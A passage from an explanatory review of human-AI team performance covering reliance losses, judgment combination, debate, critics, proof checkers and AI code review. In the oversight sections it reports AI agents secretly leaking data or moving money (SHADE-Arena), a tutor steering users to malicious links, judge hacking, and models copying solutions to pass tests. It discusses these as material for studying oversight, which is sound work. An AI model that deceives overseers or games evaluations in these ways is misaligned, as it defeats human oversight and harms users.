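The reliance loss, *R* − *R*ₘ, comes from following the AI at the wrong rate. The discrimination loss, *R*ₘ − *B*, comes from failing to distinguish cases where the AI is more likely to be right from cases where the human is. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by *R* − *R*₀, the most that combining the two members could add.

In the earlier example of 100 hotel reviews, the person and the AI were both right on 50 and disagreed on 40, of which the AI got 30 right. Suppose the AI is confident in 30 of those disagreements and right in 27, but unsure in the other ten and right in only three. An ideal decision-maker would follow the AI when it is confident and the person when it is unsure, and score 50 + 27 + 7 = 84. The table shows how many points people lose by ignoring the AI's confidence.

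| What the person does in the 40 disagreements | Score | Best score at the same rate | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the AI on 20, chosen at random | 70 | 76 | 8 | 6 |
| Follows the AI on 30, chosen at random | 75 | 84 | 0 | 9 |
| Follows the AI on all 40 | 80 | 80 | 4 | 0 |

The person who follows the AI on 30 cases relies on it exactly the right amount but scores lower than the person who always follows it. Even the ideal decision-maker accepts three wrong answers and rejects three right ones. Avoiding those six errors would raise the score to 90, but would require a way to verify the answers.

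Guo and colleagues applied their method to the LSAT questions in Bansal and colleagues' study, where people helped by the AI had outperformed both the AI and people working alone. Bansal and colleagues thought over-reliance might explain why explanations did not improve performance further. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of their shortfall from the benchmark was discrimination loss, which comes from failing to tell when to follow the AI and when not to. Changing their general level of trust would therefore have helped little.

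The estimated shortfall depends on the benchmark. When nearly every case is unique, Guo and colleagues' main method in effect lets the ideal decision-maker learn the right answer from the details of the case, so it overstates what anyone could achieve without verification. They report reaching the same conclusions with a more cautious method that groups similar cases.

They also reanalysed an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people read a defendant's profile and predicted whether the defendant would be re-arrested. The AI improved people's estimates of the probability of re-arrest but made little difference to their yes-or-no predictions. People who made their own prediction first had a lower reliance loss than people who saw the AI's prediction immediately, but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Predicting first seems to have brought their overall reliance closer to the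 right level without helping them choose which of the AI's predictions to accept.

In some tasks, choosing well when to follow the AI brings little gain. Guo and colleagues analyzed Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews and found that the rational benchmark, the score of an ideal decision-maker who could use both people's answers and the AI's, was only marginally higher than the AI's own score, because people knew very little that the AI had missed.

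### Combining independent judgments

A team can also collect the human and AI answers separately and combine them by a rule, so nobody has to decide whether to trust the AI. In an influential early study, *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (2022), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "bear" and "oven", and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers, trained to different degrees to handle the distortion, labelled the same 4,800 images and gave a probability for every category.

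The researchers then fitted a statistical model to images with known labels. The model estimated how accurate people and classifiers were, how their confidence related to their accuracy, and how closely their judgments were correlated. It used these estimates to choose the most probable label for new images. The table gives the accuracy of human-AI pairs, averaged over the five classifiers.

| Information combined | Least distorted images | Most distorted images |
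|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 89.5% | 63.6% |
| Labels and human confidence | 90.3% | 68.6% |
| Labels and AI confidence | 92.5% | 70.7% |
| Labels and both kinds of confidence | 92.7% | 72.2% |

Confidence was most useful on the hardest images. Accounting for each side's typical mistakes, such as confusing two particular categories, raised accuracy further, to 93.3% and 74.8%.

Steyvers and colleagues compared human-AI pairs with pairs of people and pairs of classifiers, which is usually a harder test than comparing them with a single member. The human-AI pairs often did better, even when one member was somewhat less accurate than the other. The estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a classifier, versus about 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers, so a person and a classifier could correct more of each other's errors. But the advantage appeared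 only when their accuracies were similar. The researchers calculated that a large difference in accuracy would rule it out even if the two were uncorrelated.

This is good evidence that combined judgments can outperform their sources without verification, but the final answer came from the model, so it doesn't show that people could combine the judgments as well. The method also needs past cases with known answers. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2025) adapts the method to language models by converting a measure of their uncertainty about each option into a probability.

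*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler rule that leaves the final decision to people. In a hybrid confirmation tree, a person and an AI judge a case independently, and if they agree, their answer is final. If they disagree, a second person judges the case and breaks the tie.

Suppose the question has two possible answers, each person is right with probability *p*, the AI is right with probability *m*, and all three err independently. The tree gives the right answer if the first person and the AI are both right, or if only one of them is right and the second person agrees with that one. Its accuracy is

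*pm* + *p*(1 − *m*)*p* + (1 − *p*)*mp*.

With people who are 80% accurate, the tree is 83.2% accurate if the AI is 60% accurate and 89.6% accurate if the AI is 80% accurate. If the AI is 95% accurate, the tree reaches only 94.4%. Rearranging the formula shows that the tree beats a single person whenever *m* is above one half, and beats the AI whenever *m* is below

*p*² / [*p*² + (1 − *p*)²],

which is about 94% when *p* is 0.8.

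If everyone is 80% accurate, the tiebreaker sides with the AI in 80% of the disagreements where it is right and 20% of those where it is wrong. They can do this without verifying anything because they are usually right themselves. An independent second opinion can therefore separate right advice from wrong, which an explanation often fails to do. This takes more human work than asking one person, but the tree requires a second person in only 32% of cases.

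Real judgments are less independent than this. Berger and colleagues applied the rule to existing human and AI answers from six datasets, covering skin cancer, deepfake videos, world events and criminal re-arrest. The rule was more accurate than individual people in all six. It was also 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than majority votes of three people, and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments. But it was less accurate than the AI alone in every dataset.

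This was true even for re-arrest, where the AI was only slightly more accurate than people. If errors had been independent, such a small difference would have favoured the tree. But people's judgments were correlated with one another and with the AI's, so the tiebreaker often repeated an earlier error. These datasets therefore support using the tree where a person must approve the decision, but they don't show complementary performance.

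### Dividing cases by confidence

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) tested when to use an AI's answer and when to ask a person. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false and earned 35 cents for each right answer. The AI, GPT-4o without internet access, gave the probability that each statement was true but no explanation. The researchers calibrated these probabilities by sorting them into 200 groups and replacing each one with the share of statements in its group that were true.

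In the first stage, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements after seeing the AI's probability. When the AI put the probability at 50%, no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. But when the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to follow the AI. The researchers used these results to design several ways of dividing the work, then tested them on 2,000 new people, who each judged 40 statements.

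| Who judged the statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 68.9% |
| People shown the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people shown its probability | 74.9% |

Dividing the statements between people and the AI outperformed either alone, beating the AI by 1.6 percentage points (*p* < 0.001). When people judged every statement with the AI's help, they did no better than the AI. Almost all of the gain came from choosing who should judge each statement, since showing people the AI's probability on the uncertain ones added only 0.2 points, which was not statistically significant.

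People in the experiment could look up the facts, and they reported using outside sources for about 63% of the statements when they saw the AI's probability. The result therefore doesn't show that people can manage without any verification. But the AI provided nothing to help them check its answers, and the rule for dividing the work used only its confidence. The experiment is best seen as evidence for combining calibrated confidence with private information, which people gained partly by searching the web.

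People made poor use of the AI's probability mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. In the first stage, 29% of the statements they rated definitely false were true, and 16% of those they rated definitely true were false. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that people gave about the right weight to the AI's probability but too much to their own evidence. They did not originally plan this analysis, and it depends on assumptions about how people form beliefs. If it is correct, persuading people to trust the AI more would address the wrong problem.

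Confident predictions also made people work less. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when it was completely unsure, though the researchers estimate that this did little harm to accuracy. Showing people only three levels of probability, similar to the broad risk categories that some courts use before trial, gave an accuracy of 72.5%, about the same as showing exact probabilities.

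The value of dividing the work depends on the AI. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, the best division would still give people a substantial but much smaller share of the statements, and would be barely more accurate than the AI alone. They based this estimate on how people had responded to GPT-4o's probabilities, not on a new experiment.

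## Checking answers from an AI that outperforms its user

When an AI is better at a task than the person using it, the person has fewer of its errors to correct. This makes the ratio *O* from the earlier condition small, so the team can outperform the AI only if the person rejects very few of its right answers. If the person can't solve any of the problems the AI gets wrong, recognising its wrong answers won't make the team better than the AI, because the person has no right answers to replace them with.

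The person could instead ask the AI to try again. Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, each attempt is independent, and the person can always tell a right answer from a wrong one. A second attempt at each question the AI got wrong then raises accuracy to 96%. The gain is smaller if the AI repeats its mistakes. Out of 100 questions, the AI first gets 20 wrong. If it fails again on 15 of those, accuracy rises only to 85%.

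Wrong answers also become harder to recognise, because a stronger AI makes fewer obvious mistakes and its remaining errors tend to fall on questions that the person finds hard too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) describe a further danger called judge hacking, in which an AI learns to exploit the biases of the people who evaluate it.

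### How much people could add to GPT-5-mini

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested whether people could improve on a stronger AI. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, covering expert knowledge, logic puzzles, factual research and long stories. For three of the sources, the task was to judge whether an AI assistant's recorded behaviour was suspicious.

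The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model from OpenAI. It answered each question 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer. Three to five people from a pool of 420 online workers, who were not experts in the subjects, also answered each question. They could search the web and consult other AI tools as long as they didn't rely only on AI, so their scores may overstate what people can do without AI.

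The researchers dropped one source because GPT-5-mini got 98.3% of its questions right. On 952 test questions from the other eight sources, GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time and the workers' majority answer 49.9% of the time. The workers were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so a team that always chose the member who was right would have scored about 78%. These figures imply that only the AI was right on about 28% of the questions, which makes *O* about 0.32.

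Xu and colleagues divided the questions between the AI and the workers by confidence, as Jain and colleagues did in fact-checking. The best rules scored 69.3%, a gain of 0.4 points, or about four questions. The study was far too small to distinguish that gain from chance. Every version used the AI's answer for at least 93% of the questions.

On the records of AI behaviour, the AI's confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one only about half the time, as expected by chance. On 191 questions from all eight sources, the best measure of confidence was higher for the right answer about 81% of the time.

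The scores on one of these three sources, SHADE-Arena, are hard to interpret. It contains logs of AI agents that had a secret harmful task alongside an ordinary one, such as leaking information while organising someone's emails. The workers were 42.2% accurate and GPT-5-mini 57.8%. But 71 of the 106 logs counted as deceptive, so calling every log deceptive would have been right about 67% of the time. A log counted as innocent if the agent completed the ordinary task but not the harmful one, so a worker who noticed a failed attempt at sabotage may have been marked wrong for a reasonable answer.

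People noticed some things that the AI missed. In another study, by Xu and colleagues, an AI tutor secretly tried to make its user do something unsafe. Human workers caught social tricks, such as coaxing the user to find a researcher's email address, while GPT-5-mini caught technical threats, such as suspicious links. Assigning each kind of case to whichever member is better at it might work better than relying on confidence, but Xu and colleagues found this pattern after seeing the results and did not test such a rule.

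Much stronger models than GPT-5-mini have appeared since, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. The share of questions that untrained people get right and the model gets wrong is probably smaller for these models, although experts might still have more to add.

### Showing people the two likeliest answers

Xu and colleagues also tested two kinds of help on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. In the first, people saw the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The table shows individual people's accuracy on 122 of these questions. GPT-5-mini alone was 37.7% accurate.

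| Help from the AI | All questions | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two likeliest answers | 38.3% | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Question split into subtasks | 26.3% | 35.8% | 20.5% |

Seeing the two answers raised people's accuracy by almost ten points, to 0.6 points above the AI's. That lead is too small to count as evidence of complementary performance. With majority answers instead, accuracy rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.5%.

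Most of the improvement came on questions that the AI had answered correctly. Xu and colleagues conclude that people relied on the AI too much. People did adopt one of its suggestions 61% of the time when its main answer was wrong, compared with 77% when it was right. But their accuracy didn't fall overall on the questions the AI got wrong. The estimates are also uncertain enough that the true gains on the two sets of questions could be similar.

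Xu and colleagues read through the individual questions and found that the suggestions helped most when they made checking easier. For example, a suggested answer to a question about a long story told people what to look for, so they could find the relevant passage. On tedious problems, such as working out a deeply nested logical expression, people tended to accept a wrong suggestion instead of doing the work. This fits the cost-benefit account of over-reliance, though the researchers did not measure effort. People also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was right.

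### Splitting a question into parts

Dividing a hard question into easier ones could let people check parts of an answer that they couldn't judge as a whole. In Xu and colleagues' second form of help, subtask delegation, GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of about nine subtasks and answered them. People had to answer the subtasks on which its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one.

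Delegating subtasks worked best when a question consisted of separate facts to look up. On 20 research questions of this kind, the majority answer was right 55% of the time with delegation, compared with 45% for unaided people and 30% for the AI. On 16 questions about long stories, delegation raised accuracy from 37.5% to 62.5%, but this only matched the AI, which had passed almost no subtasks to people. On 12 graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8%. Many of these questions required people to consider several technical constraints together, and the AI sometimes answered every subtask confidently but still reached the wrong conclusion.

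Delegation failed on all 17 questions about suspicious behaviour. In one conversation, an AI tutor gave gardening advice while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini split the question into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds and ground cover, but none were about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payments, answered them all confidently and left nothing for people to check.

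Someone could verify every subtask in these examples without learning the answer to the original question. Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model to write subtasks about the assistant's conduct, or showing people the whole conversation with suspicious parts highlighted, but both ideas remain untested.

### Questioning a model

Scalable oversight methods help people supervise AI systems on tasks they can't easily judge themselves. One simple method is to let the person question the AI before deciding. *Confirmation bias* describes an early success by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people who consulted a language model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Participants answered questions about long stories and from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

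In 2025, the two studies in *Confirmation bias* tested consultation and other simple methods on topics where people were unlikely to know anything relevant that the model didn't. The studies found no overall advantage.

### Debates between AI systems

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers while a person or a weaker AI judges the debate. The proposal rests on the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a judge who could not find the flaw in an argument might still recognise it once the other debater pointed it out.

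Early results on debate were mixed, according to Carro and colleagues. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that short debates did not make judges more accurate on questions about long stories when the judges lacked full access to the text. Michael and colleagues (2023) let only the debaters read the text, and found that debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges in the same setting, and that making the debaters more persuasive improved the results.

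Debaters who can see a hidden text can tell the judge facts that the judge has no other way to learn. This advantage disappears when the judge has the same information as the debaters. In a later study by Kenton and colleagues (2024), when no text was hidden, judges did not consistently do better with debate than by answering directly.

Comparisons with consultancy may also make debate look more useful than it is. In the studies by Michael, Khan and their colleagues, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. An ordinary AI adviser gives the answer it rates most likely to be correct, and a strong model is usually right. In 2025, *Confirmation bias* noted that no published test with human judges had shown debate to be better than freely consulting a modern frontier model.

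Carro and colleagues tested whether debate could correct people's false beliefs about ten developments in science and technology, such as supersonic aircraft. Across five experiments, they recruited 507 people, about half of whom began with a false belief about their topic. In the main experiment, people chose between two statements, read a short debate between two copies of the model Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028). With a consultant that argued for an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

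These figures give only modest support for debate. Random guessing between two options would be 50% accurate, so the debate group, which started at 41.3%, could have improved just by guessing. The consultant group started near 50%, so guessing would have made little difference to its score. The percentages suggest that about 92 people read a debate and 80 had a consultant, which is too few to be confident that the difference in their final scores wasn't due to chance.

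The debates also didn't make people better than an AI working alone. Without a debate, GPT-5.2 chose the right statement about 85% of the time. Reading a debate raised its accuracy to 90%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4b, a much smaller model, fell from 72% to 48%.

People's confidence after reading a debate was more informative. In a larger sample that included the people who later discussed the question in groups, 61% of judgments were correct. Of the 28% of judgments made with confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were correct. Weighting several people's votes by their confidence gave 65% accuracy, while group discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy.

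*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a separate experiment on claims about COVID-19, in which human judges were 70.1% accurate with the help of debate. AI judges that imitated people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were 78.5% accurate, so the human judges again did worse than AI did without them.

### AI critics

A critic is an AI that looks for faults in an answer without arguing for a different one. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites studies by Saunders and colleagues (2022) and McAleese and colleagues (2024) in which critics helped people find flaws in summaries and in code written by AI. The critics sometimes reported flaws that did not exist.

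A specific criticism can make an error much easier to check. If a critic points out that a program crashes when a list is empty, a programmer can test this by running it on an empty list. But a critic that finds no fault hasn't shown that the answer is right. Invented faults are also especially harmful when the AI is stronger than its user, because a user who believes them will reject right answers and be unable to replace them.

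*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a 2025 study of oversight in four games, including debate and a search for a hidden weakness in code. For a given gap in strength between the AI and its overseer, oversight succeeded most often in debate. It succeeded less often in all four games as the AI became stronger.

### Proof checkers

A computer can check some arguments that a person can't follow. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs so precisely that a program can test each step against fixed rules of logic. As with the certifying algorithms described earlier, the check doesn't depend on how the AI found the proof. A failed proof doesn't show that the statement is false.

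Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement it was given, but a person must still judge whether that statement is the intended one. For example, mathematicians have long tried to prove that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two, such as 11 and 13. Suppose someone translates this as "for every number *N*, there are primes *p* and *q* larger than *N* that differ by at most two". This translation doesn't require *p* and *q* to be different. Since there are infinitely many primes, it can be proved by choosing the same prime larger than *N* for both. Lean would correctly accept this short proof, even though it proves nothing about the original problem.

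The results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, announced in August 2026, are a practical example. An unreleased version of Astra produced solutions to ten problems that had been open for at least a decade. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI published a 249-page manuscript along with Lean proofs that never use "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing step.

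To verify these results, a reader can run the checker, confirm that the proofs rest on no extra unproved assumptions, and read the ten formal statements and the definitions behind them. This is far less work than following all 249 pages, but a reader who doesn't know the field may still miss a mistake in a definition.

This reading is important because the AI helped write the formal version. thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the model formalised each argument itself. If the AI misunderstood a problem, it could make the same mistake in both its proof and its formal statement, and Lean would not detect it. OpenAI says its staff helped with the formalisation and that it takes responsibility for the proofs' correctness.

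A proof checker also can't show whether a result is original. That takes people who know the literature. According to Scientific American, experts who read the manuscript said two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

Mathematicians must do much more of the checking when an AI writes its proofs in ordinary language. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review.

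### Tests of computer code

Programmers usually check code by running tests, each of which gives a program an input and compares the result with the expected one. A program can pass every test and still be wrong. Suppose a program should return the larger of two numbers, and the tests use 3 and 5, then 2 and 9. A program that always returns the second number will pass both. Correct code can also fail a test, for instance because the test requires a name that wasn't in the instructions.

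Even widely used tests can have many such faults. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, for measuring how well AI systems write software. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit estimating that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken.

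The tasks come from real software projects, and The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that many are too strict, too vague or misleading. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes a separate audit that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable. Some tests accepted only the class names the original programmers had chosen.

Anyone who relied on tests like these would discard working code. The Decoder also reports that some models had copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes. Copied code may work, so accepting it may be correct, but passing the tests doesn't show that the model can solve a new problem.

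### Reviewing code written by AI

Software companies also have programmers review each other's code changes, submitted as pull requests, before the changes become part of the product. These reviews offer a rare chance to see how AI affects checking when it produces work faster than people can read it.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. By the end of the study, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI. The total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

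| Share of all pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approving roughly twice as many without comment. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read it carefully and found nothing wrong, but this pattern suggests that reviewers had a fairly fixed amount of attention and that most of the extra work received little of it.

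People reviewed a smaller share of all changes because there were many more of them, and because the company began to let AI systems approve some automatically. The decline doesn't seem to have come from reviewers trusting AI code more. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, those attributed to AI were just as likely as the others to receive a human review, and they took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion.

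Studies of public software projects have had similar results, with some variation. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects related to AI development and found that people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate for those with such signs was typically eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the analysis adjusted for how much each contributor submitted.

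*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by people together with AI closed without explicit review. Those from developers with little responsibility for the code received less scrutiny than those from core members. For code written by people alone, the pattern was reversed. Reviewing AI code may also take more work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI code went through 11.8% more rounds of review than human code. He et al. found no such increase at their company.

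Less human review did not lead to a visible drop in quality at the company. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures don't count undiscovered faults or code that works now but will be hard to maintain. The AI reviewers may have caught most of the errors that people would have caught, or some of those errors may still be in the product.

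## Whether verifiability is necessary or sufficient

We can set out Fok and Weld's case as three premises and a conclusion:

1. To outperform both the person and the AI, a team must tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.
2. An explanation helps a person do this only if it lets them verify the answer.
3. Most explanations don't let people verify answers, and many tasks allow no easy check.
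4. Explanations therefore rarely produce complementary performance.

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves a team's decisions only as far as it lets the person verify the AI's answer. They do not claim that a human-AI team can outperform both members only if the person can verify the AI's answers. They accept that a person can also achieve complementary performance by recognising the kinds of case in which the AI tends to fail, as photographers do when they override a camera's automatic exposure in snow.

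### Choosing an answer or combining two

The first premise is that the team can outperform both members only if the person follows the AI more often when it is right than when it is wrong. The algebra given earlier proves this for cases where the person can only choose between their own answer and the AI's.

But a team can sometimes give an answer that neither member proposed, as Ferrario and colleagues point out. Suppose a flat is worth $500,000, and a buyer estimates $460,000 while the AI estimates $530,000. The average is $495,000, which is closer than either estimate, and the buyer can calculate it without knowing which estimate is better. If two estimates are equally accurate and their errors are independent with mean zero, averaging them halves the expected squared error.

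Something similar can happen when the possible answers are fixed. A person who favours answer A may read the AI's evidence for B and realise that C is correct. They benefit from the AI's evidence even though they reject its answer. The first premise therefore holds when a person chooses between two answers, but not for every way of using advice.

### How much counts as verification

If "verify" is taken strictly, to mean establishing whether an answer is correct, the second premise is false, because an explanation can provide evidence for or against an answer without proving it right or wrong. In a small study by Chen, Liao and colleagues, participants outperformed both the AI and their own unaided judgment after seeing similar cases, even though those cases did not prove which answer was correct.

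Fok and Weld also describe verifiability as a spectrum, so one could say that similar cases allow a little verification. But if anything that helps people tell right answers from wrong ones counts as partial verification, the premise is true by definition and no experiment could refute it. Fok and Weld concede that their theory "may appear self-evident", but reply that most researchers have instead worked on making models interpretable or explanations faithful. This is a good reason to state the theory, but it doesn't make the theory testable.

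To test whether verifiability is necessary or sufficient, researchers would need to measure it separately from the team's performance. They could ask one group to check a set of answers using each kind of explanation, and record how long people took and how often they were right. They could then use these results to predict which explanations would help a second group make decisions.

Explanations might also help without anyone verifying individual answers. Fok and Weld mention that an accurate AI's explanations could teach people new patterns to use in their own decisions. For example, someone might learn from an AI that fake hotel reviews rarely mention the surrounding streets, and become better at spotting fakes without its help. Fok and Weld treat this as a separate use of explanations, but it could also improve the team if the person kept working with the AI.

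### How common checkable answers are

Fok and Weld say that most explanations don't allow verification. Their table of earlier results supports this for the research available in 2023, since they judged that the explanations in 24 of its 29 rows didn't allow it. Language models have since made quotations, links and worked solutions much more common, so "most" may no longer be accurate. Many of these are still poor evidence, as the tests of citations showed.

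The claim that most tasks don't allow easy verification rests on examples, not a count. Experiments are a poor guide to how common such tasks are, because researchers keep using the same few tasks. Six of the table's 29 rows concern predicting income or whether someone will reoffend. A safer claim is that many important tasks, including lending and sentencing, involve predictions nobody can check in advance.

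### The table of 29 results

The table is Fok and Weld's main empirical evidence. It covers 25 papers, some of which contributed two rows.

| Rows | Explanations | Tasks | Enables verification | Complementary performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 19 that mark influential features or parts of an image, 2 written rationales | Mostly predicting outcomes or classifying text and images | No | No |
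| 3 | Text highlights, a written rationale, similar images | Judging reviews, LSAT questions, classifying images | No | Yes, but also without explanations |
| 5 | 4 rationales, 1 highlighted path | 4 of question answering, 1 of mazes | Yes | Yes |

The two judgments match in all 26 rows that remain after excluding the three ambiguous ones. Five positive results assigned to those 26 rows at random would match the five verifiable explanations about once in 66,000 attempts. Chance is therefore not a plausible explanation for the match, but the way Fok and Weld built the table might explain it.

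Fok and Weld don't say how they selected the studies, what rule they used to decide whether an explanation enabled verification, or whether the person deciding knew the result. Someone who knows that a team succeeded may find it easier to see how its members could have checked the answers. Some of the classifications are also hard to derive from the definition. Parrish and colleagues and Bowman and colleagues both had people answer multiple-choice questions about long texts. Parrish's participants read arguments written by other people, while Bowman's consulted a language model. Fok and Weld classified the explanations as unverifiable in Parrish's study, which found no benefit, and as verifiable in Bowman's, which found one. Questioning the model may have helped Bowman's participants, but its further answers are not independent evidence that its first one was right.

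The table also omits Chen, Liao and colleagues' study, although Fok and Weld cite it elsewhere as a case of complementary performance. If the table included it, the match would no longer be perfect.

Even with reliable judgments, the five successful studies differ from the others in several ways. None used feature importance as its main form of explanation. All five used puzzles or questions with a known answer, whereas many of the others asked people to predict an uncertain outcome. People may find it easier to judge answers to such puzzles and questions, whatever explanation they see.

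The relative accuracy of the person and the AI is another possible cause. The maze AI was about as accurate as people working alone, whereas the AI that priced flats was much more accurate than its users. Teams find it hard to outperform a much stronger AI even when they have a good way to check its advice. But a much stronger AI can't explain every failure, because people did not benefit from Carton and colleagues' AI, which was less accurate than they were.

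### Quizbowl

We can also check whether the teams in the five successful studies really outperformed both members. Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *What can AI do for me?*, studied Quizbowl, a trivia game in which players hear a question one word at a time, with the hardest clues first. A player can interrupt at any point to answer, earning ten points if right and losing five if wrong.

A computer teammate searched Wikipedia and old quiz questions for likely answers. For each question, the researchers randomly varied which of three kinds of help players saw: the computer's ten best guesses with their scores, highlights on the words in the question that influenced it, and extracts from the texts it found. They analysed answers from 30 experts and 30 novices.

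The extracts sometimes gave players something to check. One question described an essay by a man who refused to pay a poll tax because of the Mexican-American War, and an extract said that Thoreau had done so. Three experts who saw the extract named "Civil Disobedience" before half of the question had appeared. No expert without the extract answered correctly until 72% had appeared.

But novices benefited most from the extracts, while experts benefited most from the highlights in the question, which showed only what had influenced the computer. Novices also trusted the computer too much. With its help, they interrupted about as early as the experts did but were less accurate.

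Feng and Boyd-Graber compared players with and without each kind of help. The computer had no score of its own in the game because it never decided when to interrupt, and they did not report how it would have scored alone. The study therefore shows that the help improved people's play, but not that the teams outperformed both members.

### Evidence spoken aloud and shown on screen

González, Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of evidence more directly in *Human Evaluation of Spoken vs. Visual Explanations for Open-Domain QA* (2020). An AI answered factual questions from Wikipedia, and 525 online workers decided whether to accept or reject each answer. The researchers chose questions so that the AI was right on exactly half of them.

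Some workers heard only the answer. Others also heard the AI's calibrated confidence, and some of these also heard either a short summary of the evidence, the sentence containing the answer, or the whole passage. Two more groups read the sentence or the passage on a screen, again with the AI's confidence.

| Shown with the answer | Form | Correct decisions | Median seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
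| Nothing | Spoken | 57.2% | 10.2 |
| Confidence | Spoken | 68.1% | 9.4 |
| Confidence and summary | Spoken | 71.3% | 24.4 |
| Confidence and passage | Spoken | 70.4% | 44.9 |
| Confidence and sentence | Spoken | 75.6% | 24.3 |
| Confidence and sentence | On screen | 74.7% | 10.4 |
| Confidence and passage | On screen | 77.6% | 16.1 |

People made significantly better decisions when they heard the sentence than when they heard only the AI's confidence. This is good evidence for the narrow claim, because earlier experiments with highlights and rationales had found no such benefit. González and colleagues suggest that the text helped because it told people something new, whereas highlights in a review only mark words they can already see.

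The passage was much more useful on screen than read aloud. When spoken, it was no longer significantly better than giving the confidence alone. Readers could skip or reread parts of it, but listeners had to hear more than half a minute of speech.

The researchers made the evidence better than usual by removing questions where the AI's answer was right but the passage didn't support it. In one of these, the AI correctly named Oscar Nuñez as the actor who plays Oscar in "The Office", but the passage said only that he was a Cuban-American actor and comedian. People would probably have rejected more right answers if such questions had been included.

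The study also can't show complementary performance, because participants never answered a question themselves. They earned 15 cents for accepting a right answer and lost 15 cents for accepting a wrong one, so accepting everything would have earned nothing on average. Participants earned more than that, but the study did not measure how many questions they could answer without the AI.

We can estimate what would have happened if people had answered the question themselves whenever they rejected the AI's answer. The reported figures imply that people who heard the sentence accepted about 85% of right answers and 34% of wrong ones, while those who heard only the confidence accepted about 76% and 40%. If people's errors were independent of the AI's, a person who heard the sentence and could correctly answer between 18% and 71% of the questions alone would outperform both the AI and their own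 unaided judgment. With only the confidence, the range would be 28% to 66%. Evidence would therefore make complementary performance possible for more people, but it wouldn't be necessary.

### Questions, mazes and conversations

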